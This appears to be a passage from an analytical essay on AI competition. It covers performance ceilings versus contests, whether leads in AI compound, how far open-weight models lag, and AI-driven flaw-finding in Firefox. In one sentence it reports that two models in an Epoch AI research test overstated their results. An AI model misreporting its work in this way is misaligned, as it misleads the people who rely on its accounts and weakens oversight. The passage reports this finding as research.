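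Those better models are worth more only if further improvement helps with the task. Pilz and colleagues call the point where it stops helping a performance ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so there was little left to gain. A device that responds to a fixed set of spoken commands doesn't get more useful when its model learns to recognise rare words. Raffel similarly doubts that anyone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can settle a mathematical conjecture. At a ceiling, the leader gains almost nothing from the performance effect, while the access effect keeps helping everyone else, so the lead shrinks.

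A company can keep its customers after it loses that lead. Pilz and colleagues mention Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, making it a nuisance to switch to an equally good rival. Because its customers have other reasons to stay, such a company may be able to give up more performance for safety than its lead in capability would suggest.

The opposite case is zero-sum competition, in which all the value comes from doing better than an opponent, and a marginal advantage can bring a disproportionately large reward. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of share trading, lawsuits, and entertainment, where companies compete for limited attention. They add that such a market can still grow. For example, film studios may compete for the same viewers' time while viewers get better films.

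Contest sensitivity probably varies widely between these examples. The fastest trader takes the whole profit, but the side with the better argument can still lose a case on the facts, and viewers don't all choose the same film. A studio could therefore give up some capability for safety at far less risk than a trading firm could.

### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues turned the question of who catches up into a mathematical one. They write *P*(*C*) for the performance a developer reaches with an amount *C* of effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Two developers start with the same amount, *C*₀. One multiplies it by *a* every year, thanks to progress that everybody shares, and the other multiplies it by a larger number, *b*, because it also keeps raising its budget. A measure of performance is "meek" if, for every such *a*, *b* and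 *C*₀,

*P*(*C*₀ × *b*^*t*) − *P*(*C*₀ × *a*^*t*) → 0 as the number of years *t* grows

The developer with the fixed budget eventually does as well as the other on a "meek" measure, but on a "mighty" measure some gap remains forever, although it needn't widen. Fogelson and colleagues assume that performance changes smoothly with computing power and never falls when computing power rises. The second assumption is mild, since a developer whose larger model performs worse can keep using the old one.

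They then prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' scores keep rising towards the same limit, so the gap between them eventually shrinks towards zero. The proof applies to any subject, including exam marks, the share of forms filled in correctly, and the loss in the original meek-models equation, which has a lower limit instead of an upper one.

Measures without a limit need a second test. If their growth is regular enough, they are meek only when

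*P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0 as *C* grows

The double logarithm comes from comparing the two developers' computing, which grows exponentially. The logarithms of their computing are *t* log *b* + log *C*₀ and *t* log *a* + log *C*₀, and the difference between these still grows every year. After another logarithm, the difference settles at log(log *b* / log *a*), which is 0.66 with the growth rates from the meek-models calculation, about 14-fold and 3.92-fold a year. The gap therefore stays constant on a measure that grows exactly like log log *C*, and the poorer developer catches up only on a measure that grows more slowly.

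Almost nothing of practical interest grows that slowly. Raising computing from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ calculations would add only 0.69 to log log *C*, and nobody would pay for so little progress. So in practice, the test is whether the measure has a limit. The classification also holds if computing grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though catching up takes longer.

### One skill on two scales

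The same skill can have a limit on one scale and none on another. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch of work. The other wants to hand over ever longer jobs and accepts a certain risk of failure. The first can't do better than 100% accuracy, so she will eventually see no difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, while the second will keep seeing a difference as the jobs get longer.

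Fogelson and colleagues plotted both engineers' interests with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Their calculation starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and doubles the horizon every seven months. A developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published formulas give these values:

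| Date | One-hour task, growing budget | One-hour task, fixed budget | Time horizon, growing budget | Time horizon, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 12% success | 12% success | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Late 2026 | 84% | 51% | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| Start of 2030 | 99% | 86% | 320 hours | 8 hours |
| Start of 2035 | over 99.9% | 99% | 120,000 hours | 220 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap is widest in late 2026, at about 34 percentage points, and has almost disappeared by 2035. By then, one time horizon is sixty years of one person's work and the other is about five weeks. Fogelson and colleagues call the plot stylised and don't offer it as a forecast. METR's measurements also cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, so they can't show how quickly models improve at other work.

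The error rate links the two scales. If a job consists of independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with a small probability *ε*, the longest job it can finish half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles that length from 69 steps to 138, and the length grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

Engineers often describe low error rates in "nines of reliability". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. For a model that has to produce *T* tokens without a mistake, Fogelson and colleagues derive the error from the scaling law for loss:

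*ε* ≈ *T* × *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *A* × *C*^(−*α*) is the loss above its floor. Halving the error means halving that part of the loss, which takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much computing, or roughly 90 times with a widely used estimate of *α*. Adding one more nine means cutting errors tenfold, which would take about three million times as much. Each further multiplication by that factor adds another nine, without limit, so the number of nines is a mighty measure even though accuracy is a meek one.

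The figure of 90 seems too pessimistic for current models. At the growth rates in Fogelson and colleagues' own plot, effective computing takes about 22 months to grow 90-fold. If each halving of the error doubles the time horizon, the horizon should double every 22 months, but METR found that it doubles every seven. Either errors fall faster than the scaling law for loss implies, perhaps because developers now train models in other ways too, or long tasks aren't chains of independent steps. This problem undermines the estimated speed of convergence but not the classification, which depends only on a steady relationship between computing and errors.

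### Which scale matters

Another nine of reliability is worth as much to a buyer as the last one only if the number of tasks, or the harm from each failure, has grown tenfold in the meantime. Suppose a bank handles 100 million payments a year. Going from three nines (99.9%) to four prevents 90,000 failures, and going from four to five prevents only 9,000 more. If each failure does the same harm, the value of reliability has a ceiling.

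Safety can switch scales in this way. Fogelson and colleagues consider a test that records how often a model misbehaves. The score can't fall below zero, and a developer could report steady progress towards that limit. But more capable models can do more damage each time they misbehave. If each year misbehaviour becomes half as common but the average incident does three times as much harm, the expected harm grows by 50% a year. A developer that judges its safety work by the test score would think it could spend less when it needed to spend more.

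Measures of capability with no upper limit are also easy to confuse with contests. The delegating engineer wants a model that can take on longer jobs, but she loses nothing when someone else's model can take on even longer ones. Her reward is absolute, even though it has no ceiling. If a safety precaution shortens the longest job her model can do from 100 hours to 90, she loses the value of those ten hours whatever her competitors do, but the loss doesn't put her under pressure to match them.

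Games show what an opponent adds. A common way to rate players gives each a strength, *γ* (gamma), so that player 1 beats player 2 with probability

*p* = *γ*₁ / (*γ*₁ + *γ*₂)

A player's chance of winning is their share of the total strength, as in a lottery where a player of strength *γ* holds *γ* tickets. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, so a contest that depends on the ratio of strengths also depends on the difference between ratings. Studies of Hex, Connect Four, chess and other games found that strength grows as a power of the amount of computing. Whether strength has a ceiling depends on the game, and in one study extra computing during play eventually stopped helping. Chess programs may keep improving for a long time, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Against an opponent who stays the same, the chance of winning can't exceed 100%, and programs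 with small budgets now win about as often as those with large ones.

Players who fall behind don't catch up with an opponent who keeps improving. Suppose, for simplicity, that strength is proportional to computing power and that a rival's computing power grows three times as fast as yours. If you start level, you win one game in four after a year and one in 244 after five years, though both of you would still beat every human player.

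If chance plays no part, a prize for rank alone goes to the leader even when everyone is approaching the same ceiling, because the leader is still slightly ahead. Fogelson and colleagues' theorems don't cover such prizes, since the payoff depends on several developers' capabilities at once. But the researchers note that if chance plays a steady part in who wins, the weaker side's odds approach fifty-fifty as the gap shrinks.

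The effect of a policy can depend on whether capability is measured on a scale with a ceiling. Governments restrict exports of AI chips to hold back a rival. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, for a capability with a ceiling, such controls only delay a rival whose own computing keeps growing exponentially. For a capability without a ceiling, the controls can keep the rival behind permanently. A government would need to know which capabilities it was worried about before it could tell how long the controls would work.

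### Inside a profession

Sergey Alexashenko, who writes a newsletter about AI and technology, sorted office work along these lines in April 2026. Alexashenko, in *Commoditizing Intelligence*, distinguishes tasks with "defined success", which nobody can do better once they are done, from tasks with "no skill cap". He expects companies to learn the capped tasks with the best models and then switch to cheaper ones. Some of his examples are:

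| Field | Defined success | In between | No skill cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Filing forms, tracking deadlines | Research on settled issues | Negotiation, oral argument |
| Software | Routine code, documentation | Debugging existing code | Defence against live attackers |
| Health care | Billing, referral paperwork | Summaries of cases | Difficult diagnoses |
| Teaching | Marking objective tests | Feedback on essays | Motivating a student |
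| Human resources | Scheduling interviews | Finding candidates | Persuading scarce candidates |

Alexashenko had his AI draw up the full list, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence of how much work falls into each column. The last column also mixes tasks with different kinds of reward. A negotiator has an opponent. A doctor with a difficult case doesn't, and the patient gains nothing from a diagnosis that is better than correct. Motivating a student may have no upper limit, but one teacher's success doesn't make another's students worse off. Alexashenko says that uncapped tasks often, but not always, involve competition.

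Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a small experiment on negotiation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office took part for a week in December 2025. Each had $100, and Claude models bought and sold their belongings for them. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel test that the participants didn't know about, Anthropic gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. The people with the stronger model got better results.

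This one activity has both absolute and relative rewards. A model only has to be good enough to describe a snowboard and agree on a sale, but the price depends partly on how it compares with the other side's model. The participants with the weaker model didn't notice that they had done worse. If that is common, people may think their model is good enough when a stronger one would get them better deals, and buy cheaper or slower models than they would if they knew. The experiment can't show how common it is, because it involved only one company's staff, inexpensive goods and that company's own models.

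A more serious objection to sorting tasks is that developers sell one general model for all of them. A safety measure that weakens or delays the model does so for every task, including the most competitive, so a developer may refuse the measure even though most of its customers would never notice.

But many safety measures don't have to apply to every use of a model. A hospital can require a person to approve each of a model's decisions without slowing down a trader who uses the same model. Users can also choose different models. Raffel cites reports that small models, given the right tools, are now nearly as useful for coding as the best models of late 2025 and run on ordinary home computers. The distinction between tasks is therefore most useful to people who deploy AI. It helps developers only to the extent that they can separate one use from another.

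### Classifying a task

The theorems and examples, together with the arguments about races and slow adoption, suggest five questions to ask about any task.

1. **Does an opponent adapt?** If so, no fixed level stays sufficient. Pilz and colleagues mention a content filter in which a weak model already catches most harmful phrases, so that a better one adds little. That holds only as long as the people who post them don't start rewording them.

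2. **Does the value have a cap?** The answer should be in units the user cares about, such as money or lives, because test scores nearly always have a cap. If the value does have one, it also matters how far above the necessary level the user is.

3. **Can a latecomer still use the result?** A company that gets a good translation system a year late loses a year of use. A trader who reaches an outdated price late gets nothing.

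4. **Does the first to arrive take the prize?** If it does, delay is the dangerous cost. The answer can differ between people involved in the same task. A drug company that comes second may lose the patent, but patients can use the drug whoever owns it.

5. **Does something other than AI set the pace?** When a project is waiting for a court date or a building permit, a better model gains little, and a developer may be able to test its system in the meantime at no extra delay.

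The answers can conflict. Suppose a tax office uses AI to find fraud. Fraudsters adapt, which makes the task a contest. But the office can't recover more than people owe, a system that arrives late is still useful from then on, and the first office to build one gets no extra reward. Suppose also that its inspectors can pursue 1,000 cases a year and its present system finds 5,000 solid ones. If a safer system found 4,000, including the largest frauds, the office could switch to it without collecting any less. It would have to reconsider only if fraudsters learned to hide so well that the number of solid cases approached 1,000, or if the government hired more inspectors.

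## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades

A tax office can switch to a safer system because its reward doesn't depend on who has the best AI. Its government might still refuse to let AI developers slow down if it believes that today's best system will help build tomorrow's. If that's right, a small lead in AI research could become a large lead in every field that uses AI. Thresholds would still matter to the tax office, but they would matter much less to strategy, because the leader would soon be the first to pass every threshold and be ahead in every contest. Others, however, expect followers to keep catching up.

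### Four gaps that feed each other

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled this disagreement with two economies, a leader and a follower. The leader may have better AI technology, wider use of AI, more of the hardware that runs it, and more of other capital, such as factories. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means they are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

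The gaps between leader and follower in technology, use and hardware can widen one another. Better technology encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience and data that improve the technology. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware and allows still wider use. Meanwhile, the follower narrows the gaps by copying the technology, adopting it a little later and building its own data centres.

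When hardware is plentiful, two equations decide which side wins. In slightly simplified notation, with *x* for the technology gap and *z* for the gap in use, they are:

yearly change in *x* = *g* × *x* + *β* × *z*

yearly change in *z* = *ρ* × *x* − *m* × *z*

The number *β* (beta) is how much technology improves through use, *ρ* (rho) is how much use increases when technology improves, and *m* is how fast the follower catches up in use. The sign of *g* matters most. It is negative if copying erodes a technology lead, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying can offset.

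Suppose the follower closes 20% of each gap a year, so *g* is −0.2 and *m* is 0.2. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If both are 0.3, the gaps double about every seven years, even though the follower copies just as fast. The leader would then go from twice the follower's level to four times and then sixteen times. When *g* is negative, the gaps grow if *β* × *ρ* is larger than the product of the two catch-up rates.

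This is why Sytsma considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance. In the model, a positive *g* always makes the gaps grow, but strong enough links between technology and use can also make them grow.

Hardware shortages slow the leader down, but they can also protect its lead if it spends its extra income on more hardware than the follower can afford. Suppose the follower again closes 20% of the technology and hardware gaps each year. If AI infrastructure gets 0.3% of national income, roughly the share the world spent on cloud computing in 2025, then under Sytsma's formula the gaps grow only if *β* is above 13. The simulations never use a value above 1. If infrastructure gets 10%, as in a wartime mobilisation, a *β* of 0.2 is enough for the gaps to grow.

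### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times. The gaps closed in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% they grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 30% higher. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. That leader could spend a tenth of its income on hardware, which would be ten times the follower's entire income.

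The leader's initial advantages lasted between 3 and 24 months before they began to fade. When investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the results were:

| Head start | Gaps close | Gaps grow slowly | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. If we treat a safety delay as a shorter head start, a leader that gave up one year of a two-year head start would lower its chance of a hundredfold gap only from 62% to 57%. Each row covers 500 runs, so differences of a few points may be chance. Giving up the whole head start is much more dangerous, because the rival could then take a lead that grows.

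The 51% depends heavily on the ranges. Sytsma drew *g* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so *g* was positive in about five runs in eight, meaning that a technology lead reinforces itself. These runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The published counts imply that about 78% of them ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other runs. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that *g* is positive would therefore get about 13% instead of 51%.

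The upper limit for *g* is also questionable. It comes from a scenario in which only the leader automates AI research and its software improves four times as fast as before. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Here 1.4 is the normal yearly growth of software efficiency on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to doubling every six months. But the result is how much the gap would grow each year, whereas *g* is a proportion of the gap. A leader that is always four times as fast adds the same amount to its lead every year. For the lead to compound as the equations assume, its speed advantage must also keep growing.

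Self-reinforcing leads took about ten years on average to produce a hundredfold gap, and other leads took longer. Self-reinforcing leads were also harder for outsiders to stop. Sytsma tested restrictions on the leader's chips and infrastructure that began once its income was five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without a self-reinforcing technology lead, but in only 6% of cases with one.

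The model assumes that AI can do any work a person can do. It leaves out alignment failure, misuse and loss of control, so being ahead never harms the leader and safety work could only slow the leader down. The results therefore describe what a lead is worth if everyone's systems stay under control, and can't be used to work out how much of that lead to give up to keep them that way.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

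Whether *g* is positive depends partly on how much AI already helps build its successors, and the evidence on that is mixed. Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026), but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

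By the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was giving a different account. He told the Financial Times in an interview that AI's help in improving AI was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their rapid release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of the models in five weeks.

Both statements may be true. AI can make debugging and data preparation much faster while chips or people's decisions still limit the speed of the whole process. The four releases are weak evidence of faster research, because a lab can prepare several versions of a model at the same time. Kavukcuoglu also didn't claim that the process runs without people.

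Results from tests of research skill are similarly uneven. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Experiments use most of AI labs' computing budgets, so choosing them better could save a lot of computing power.

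Inventing a new method seems to be harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented, which the models hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. A lab whose AI can choose good experiments but can't yet find important new ideas may get through its existing research programme faster but still need people to come up with the next one.

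The AI Futures Project expects this to change soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The forecast therefore relies more on the labs' own experience than it might appear to, though an early speed-up at one lab is also what we would expect to see first if the forecast is right.

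Even a large speed-up wouldn't necessarily make the lead grow. If a rival gets an equally good AI researcher three months later, it gets the same speed-up three months later. The leader gains further ground only if it can use its head start to get the next improvement sooner, or if it can run many more copies than the rival. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that leaders can gain ground in the second way. In April, its author thought the gains from running more of the best models were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to become game-changing within a few years.

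### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on catching up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese labs make most of the leading ones. To measure the lag, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took an open model's score on an index of several tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it.

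On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at its release. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024. Across these four models, the lag at release neither grew nor shrank steadily.

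Other measurements vary with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK government's AI safety institute:

| Published | Skill | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
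| August 2026 | Cyber security | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General | 3 months | Raschka |

Open models probably lag by more than three months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise finds closed models more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Labs also have models they haven't released. For instance, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, outsiders couldn't use it to measure how far behind they were.

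A country or company may also be close behind the leader in technology but far behind in use and hardware. A shorter essay on the RAND model, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the example of DeepSeek. Efficient training can bring a follower's models close to the best ones without giving it enough data centres to run them for a whole economy.

But the gap in use doesn't always favour the country with the best models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) argues that cheap, open Chinese models create their own cycle of adoption and improvement. By March, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. By December the number was over 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In one web design test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Claude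 Fable 5 at less than a tenth of the price. If learning from use matters as much as Sytsma's model allows, the follower could be the one to benefit. The number of variants is only a rough sign of such learning, because a downloaded model doesn't automatically send data back to its maker.

### Distillation and chips

The followers have stayed this close with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Followers can try to make up for the shortfall by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on answers from the leaders' models (distillation).

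Epoch AI doubts that the first two can close a tenfold gap. Better-funded labs can test more ideas, pay more for researchers, and copy their rivals too. Copying also takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a lab that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it.

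Distillation helps followers more. Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that it can cut the computing a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not by a factor of ten. It also requires little data. Researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Smaller copies perform worse. On a mathematics test where DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, a copy nearly as large scored 73%, and one with a twenty-fifth as many active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token) scored 29%.

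Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower has to do something else to overtake. It also ties the follower's rate of progress to the leader's. If AI research makes the leader's models improve twice as fast, a follower that trains on their answers may speed up too. A lab that keeps its strongest model private for safety reasons prevents followers from training on that model's answers, which may lengthen the lab's lead and make up for some of the time it spends on caution.

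Chip controls lengthen the lag by making it harder for followers to train and test new models. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, partly for this reason. The longer term was less certain, because China might learn to make enough advanced chips of its own.

Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power.

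A lab's average lag is roughly its lag at release plus half the time until its next release. If Moonshot is two months behind at each release and releases a major model every six months, its average lag is five months. With a year between releases, its average lag would be eight months, even if each new model were still two months behind. The lag of the best Chinese model would grow less, since other labs release models in between. The new rule is too recent to have affected any of the measurements above.

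Chips also explain only part of the lag. Amazon, which faces no export controls, makes the best American open model, Ergo. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

### What would settle the question

Gaps in test scores are a poor guide to whether a lead is growing, because scores with an upper limit tend to converge whether or not the leader is getting further ahead in time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the US lead in scores at around 3%, the smallest on record, but the US lead in time may not have shrunk.

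The gap in points can also grow even if the follower stays the same number of days behind. On Raschka's index, Kimi is 93 days behind the best closed model, which gained 31 points in that time. If everyone progressed twice as fast and the lag stayed at 93 days, the gap would be about 62 points, and the follower would do worse in a contest that depends on the difference in capability.

A lag that keeps growing in months would show this. If a follower needs five weeks to make the progress the leader made in four, its lag grows by a week every five weeks, so a three-month lag becomes more than five months after a year. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In this example, a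 follower three months behind would need nearly four months to reach that level. So far, general measurements put the backward-looking lag at three or four months in late 2025, spring 2026 and again in December, but they use different tests and leave out unreleased models.

Even a growing lag wouldn't prove that the lead compounds, since chip controls could have the same effect. A better test would compare the leading American labs, which can all buy advanced chips, using the dates on which each lab's internal models first reached a given level. If the front-runner's lead, measured in months, grew over a year or two without a matching change in the labs' chips or budgets, compounding would be the most likely explanation. If AI took over most research and the other labs still stayed a few months behind, *g* would probably not be positive.

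Waiting for that evidence would make restrictions on the leader less likely to work. In Sytsma's simulations with a self-reinforcing lead, strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in about 25% of cases if they began early, but in only 12% if they began once the income gap was fivefold. A lag of a few months between models is far from a fivefold gap between economies, so a year of careful measurement would probably cause only part of that drop.

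## Cyber security: finding every flaw or beating an opponent

Attackers and defenders in cyber security keep responding to each other, so it looks like the clearest contest of all. If it is a contest, a defender who accepts a weaker or later model for safety gives attackers an advantage. But in April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can win "decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. Mozilla claims that a program contains a limited number of flaws and that AI can find them all.

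Both views can be right because defenders do several different jobs. Removing flaws from a program has a threshold, because once none are left, an attacker with a better model still has nothing to find. Getting a fix to users before attackers exploit the flaw is a first-to-cross race. Driving out an intruder already inside a network is a contest.

### Whether the flaws run out

Firefox's team began searching with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The model went through nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as security flaws and fixed those in Firefox 148. Fourteen were serious, equal to almost a fifth of all the serious flaws it had fixed in 2025. The team then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws the model had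 found. (The official list for that release has only 41 entries, partly because Mozilla grouped many flaws together.)

Mozilla's argument is about the cost of searching for flaws. An attacker needs only one flaw and can pay a skilled person to look for it for months, while a defender has to find every flaw in millions of lines of code. This favoured attackers as long as people could find flaws that machines couldn't. Mozilla has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, so a defender can now search everything cheaply. The model also found no flaws that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of flaw, because Firefox was designed in modules that people can understand.

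Even if the number of flaws in a browser is finite, it can still be large. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber had helped to find another 81 serious flaws in Firefox by November. Firefox 159, released in late October, contained 167 security fixes, and TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with helping to find the flaws. The search with Mythos Preview clearly left some flaws in the browser, which is consistent with Mozilla's statement in April that its work wasn't finished.

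These counts can't show whether the supply of flaws is shrinking, because Mozilla used to group memory flaws that its own staff found and now publishes a separate notice for each. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of public records are not a reliable measure of security anyway.

A better way to estimate how many flaws a program has is the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose two models search the same version of a program separately. One finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second model found 40% of the first model's flaws, so its 80 are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 200. If the lists hardly overlapped, most of the flaws would still be undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both models find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

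### How complete the search has to be

Suppose a program has 300 flaws. An attacker's model can find half of them, and the defender has fixed a share *d*. If the two searches are independent, then on average

usable flaws = 300 × 0.5 × (1 − *d*)

If the defender fixes 90% of the flaws, the attacker has about 15 usable ones, and if the defender fixes 99%, about 1.5. Giving the attacker a perfect model only doubles these numbers, to 30 and 3, whereas raising the defender's coverage from 90% to 99% divides the number of usable flaws by ten. A defender who fixes 99% is safer against an attacker who can find every remaining flaw (3 usable) than a defender who fixes 90% is against an attacker who can find only a fifth of them (6 usable). So coverage matters more here than the gap between the two models.

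But the defender has to find almost every flaw. If three flaws are left and the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each, the attacker finds at least one seven times in eight. Even one remaining flaw gives the attacker a 50% chance. Mozilla reduces this danger by building Firefox in layers, so that an attacker often needs more than one flaw. If two of the three remaining flaws are in one layer and the third is in another, and the attacker needs one from each, the chance falls to three in eight.

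The two sides probably don't search independently, especially if they use similar models. These are the average numbers of usable flaws under three assumptions:

| Defender fixes | Attacker can find | Both find the same flaws easy | Searches are independent | Attacker is best at what the defender missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 90% | 95% | 15 | 28.5 | 30 |
| 99% | 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
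| 99% | 95% | 0 | 2.9 | 3 |

If both sides find the same flaws easy, searching for flaws becomes a contest over who has the better model. The attacker gets nothing until its model is better than the defender's, and then it gets every flaw that its model can find and the defender's can't. The 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found don't show how close Firefox is to this case, since the model may search differently from Mythos Preview or may just be better. In any case, the attacker can't use more flaws than the defender has left, which is at most three once the defender has found 99% of them.

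New code is a bigger problem for Mozilla's claim. If each release adds *n* new flaws and each search removes a share *f* of those present, the number left after a search settles at

*n* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

With 20 new flaws per release and searches that catch 90%, about two remain. If AI writes most of the code, each release adds 200 flaws, and the program becomes so hard to follow that searches catch only 60%, then about 133 remain, however many times the defender repeats the search. Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI writes more of a program, people may stop being able to understand it, and its flaws may get more complicated as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla wants critical software such as browsers to stay comprehensible to people. If code that nobody understands is quicker to produce, keeping software comprehensible is a safety cost.

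### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Let *F* be the average time this takes and *A* the average time attackers need to find the flaw and exploit it. If both times vary randomly, with a constant chance of finishing each day, the chance that attackers come first is

*F* / (*F* + *A*)

Suppose attackers need 100 weeks on average. A defender who takes two weeks loses this race about 2% of the time, and one who takes half a year loses about 21%. The defender can improve these odds without a better model by hiring more people to write and test fixes.

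People who fix software are now the scarce resource. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, and searched open-source programs itself. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix. Some maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers, had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

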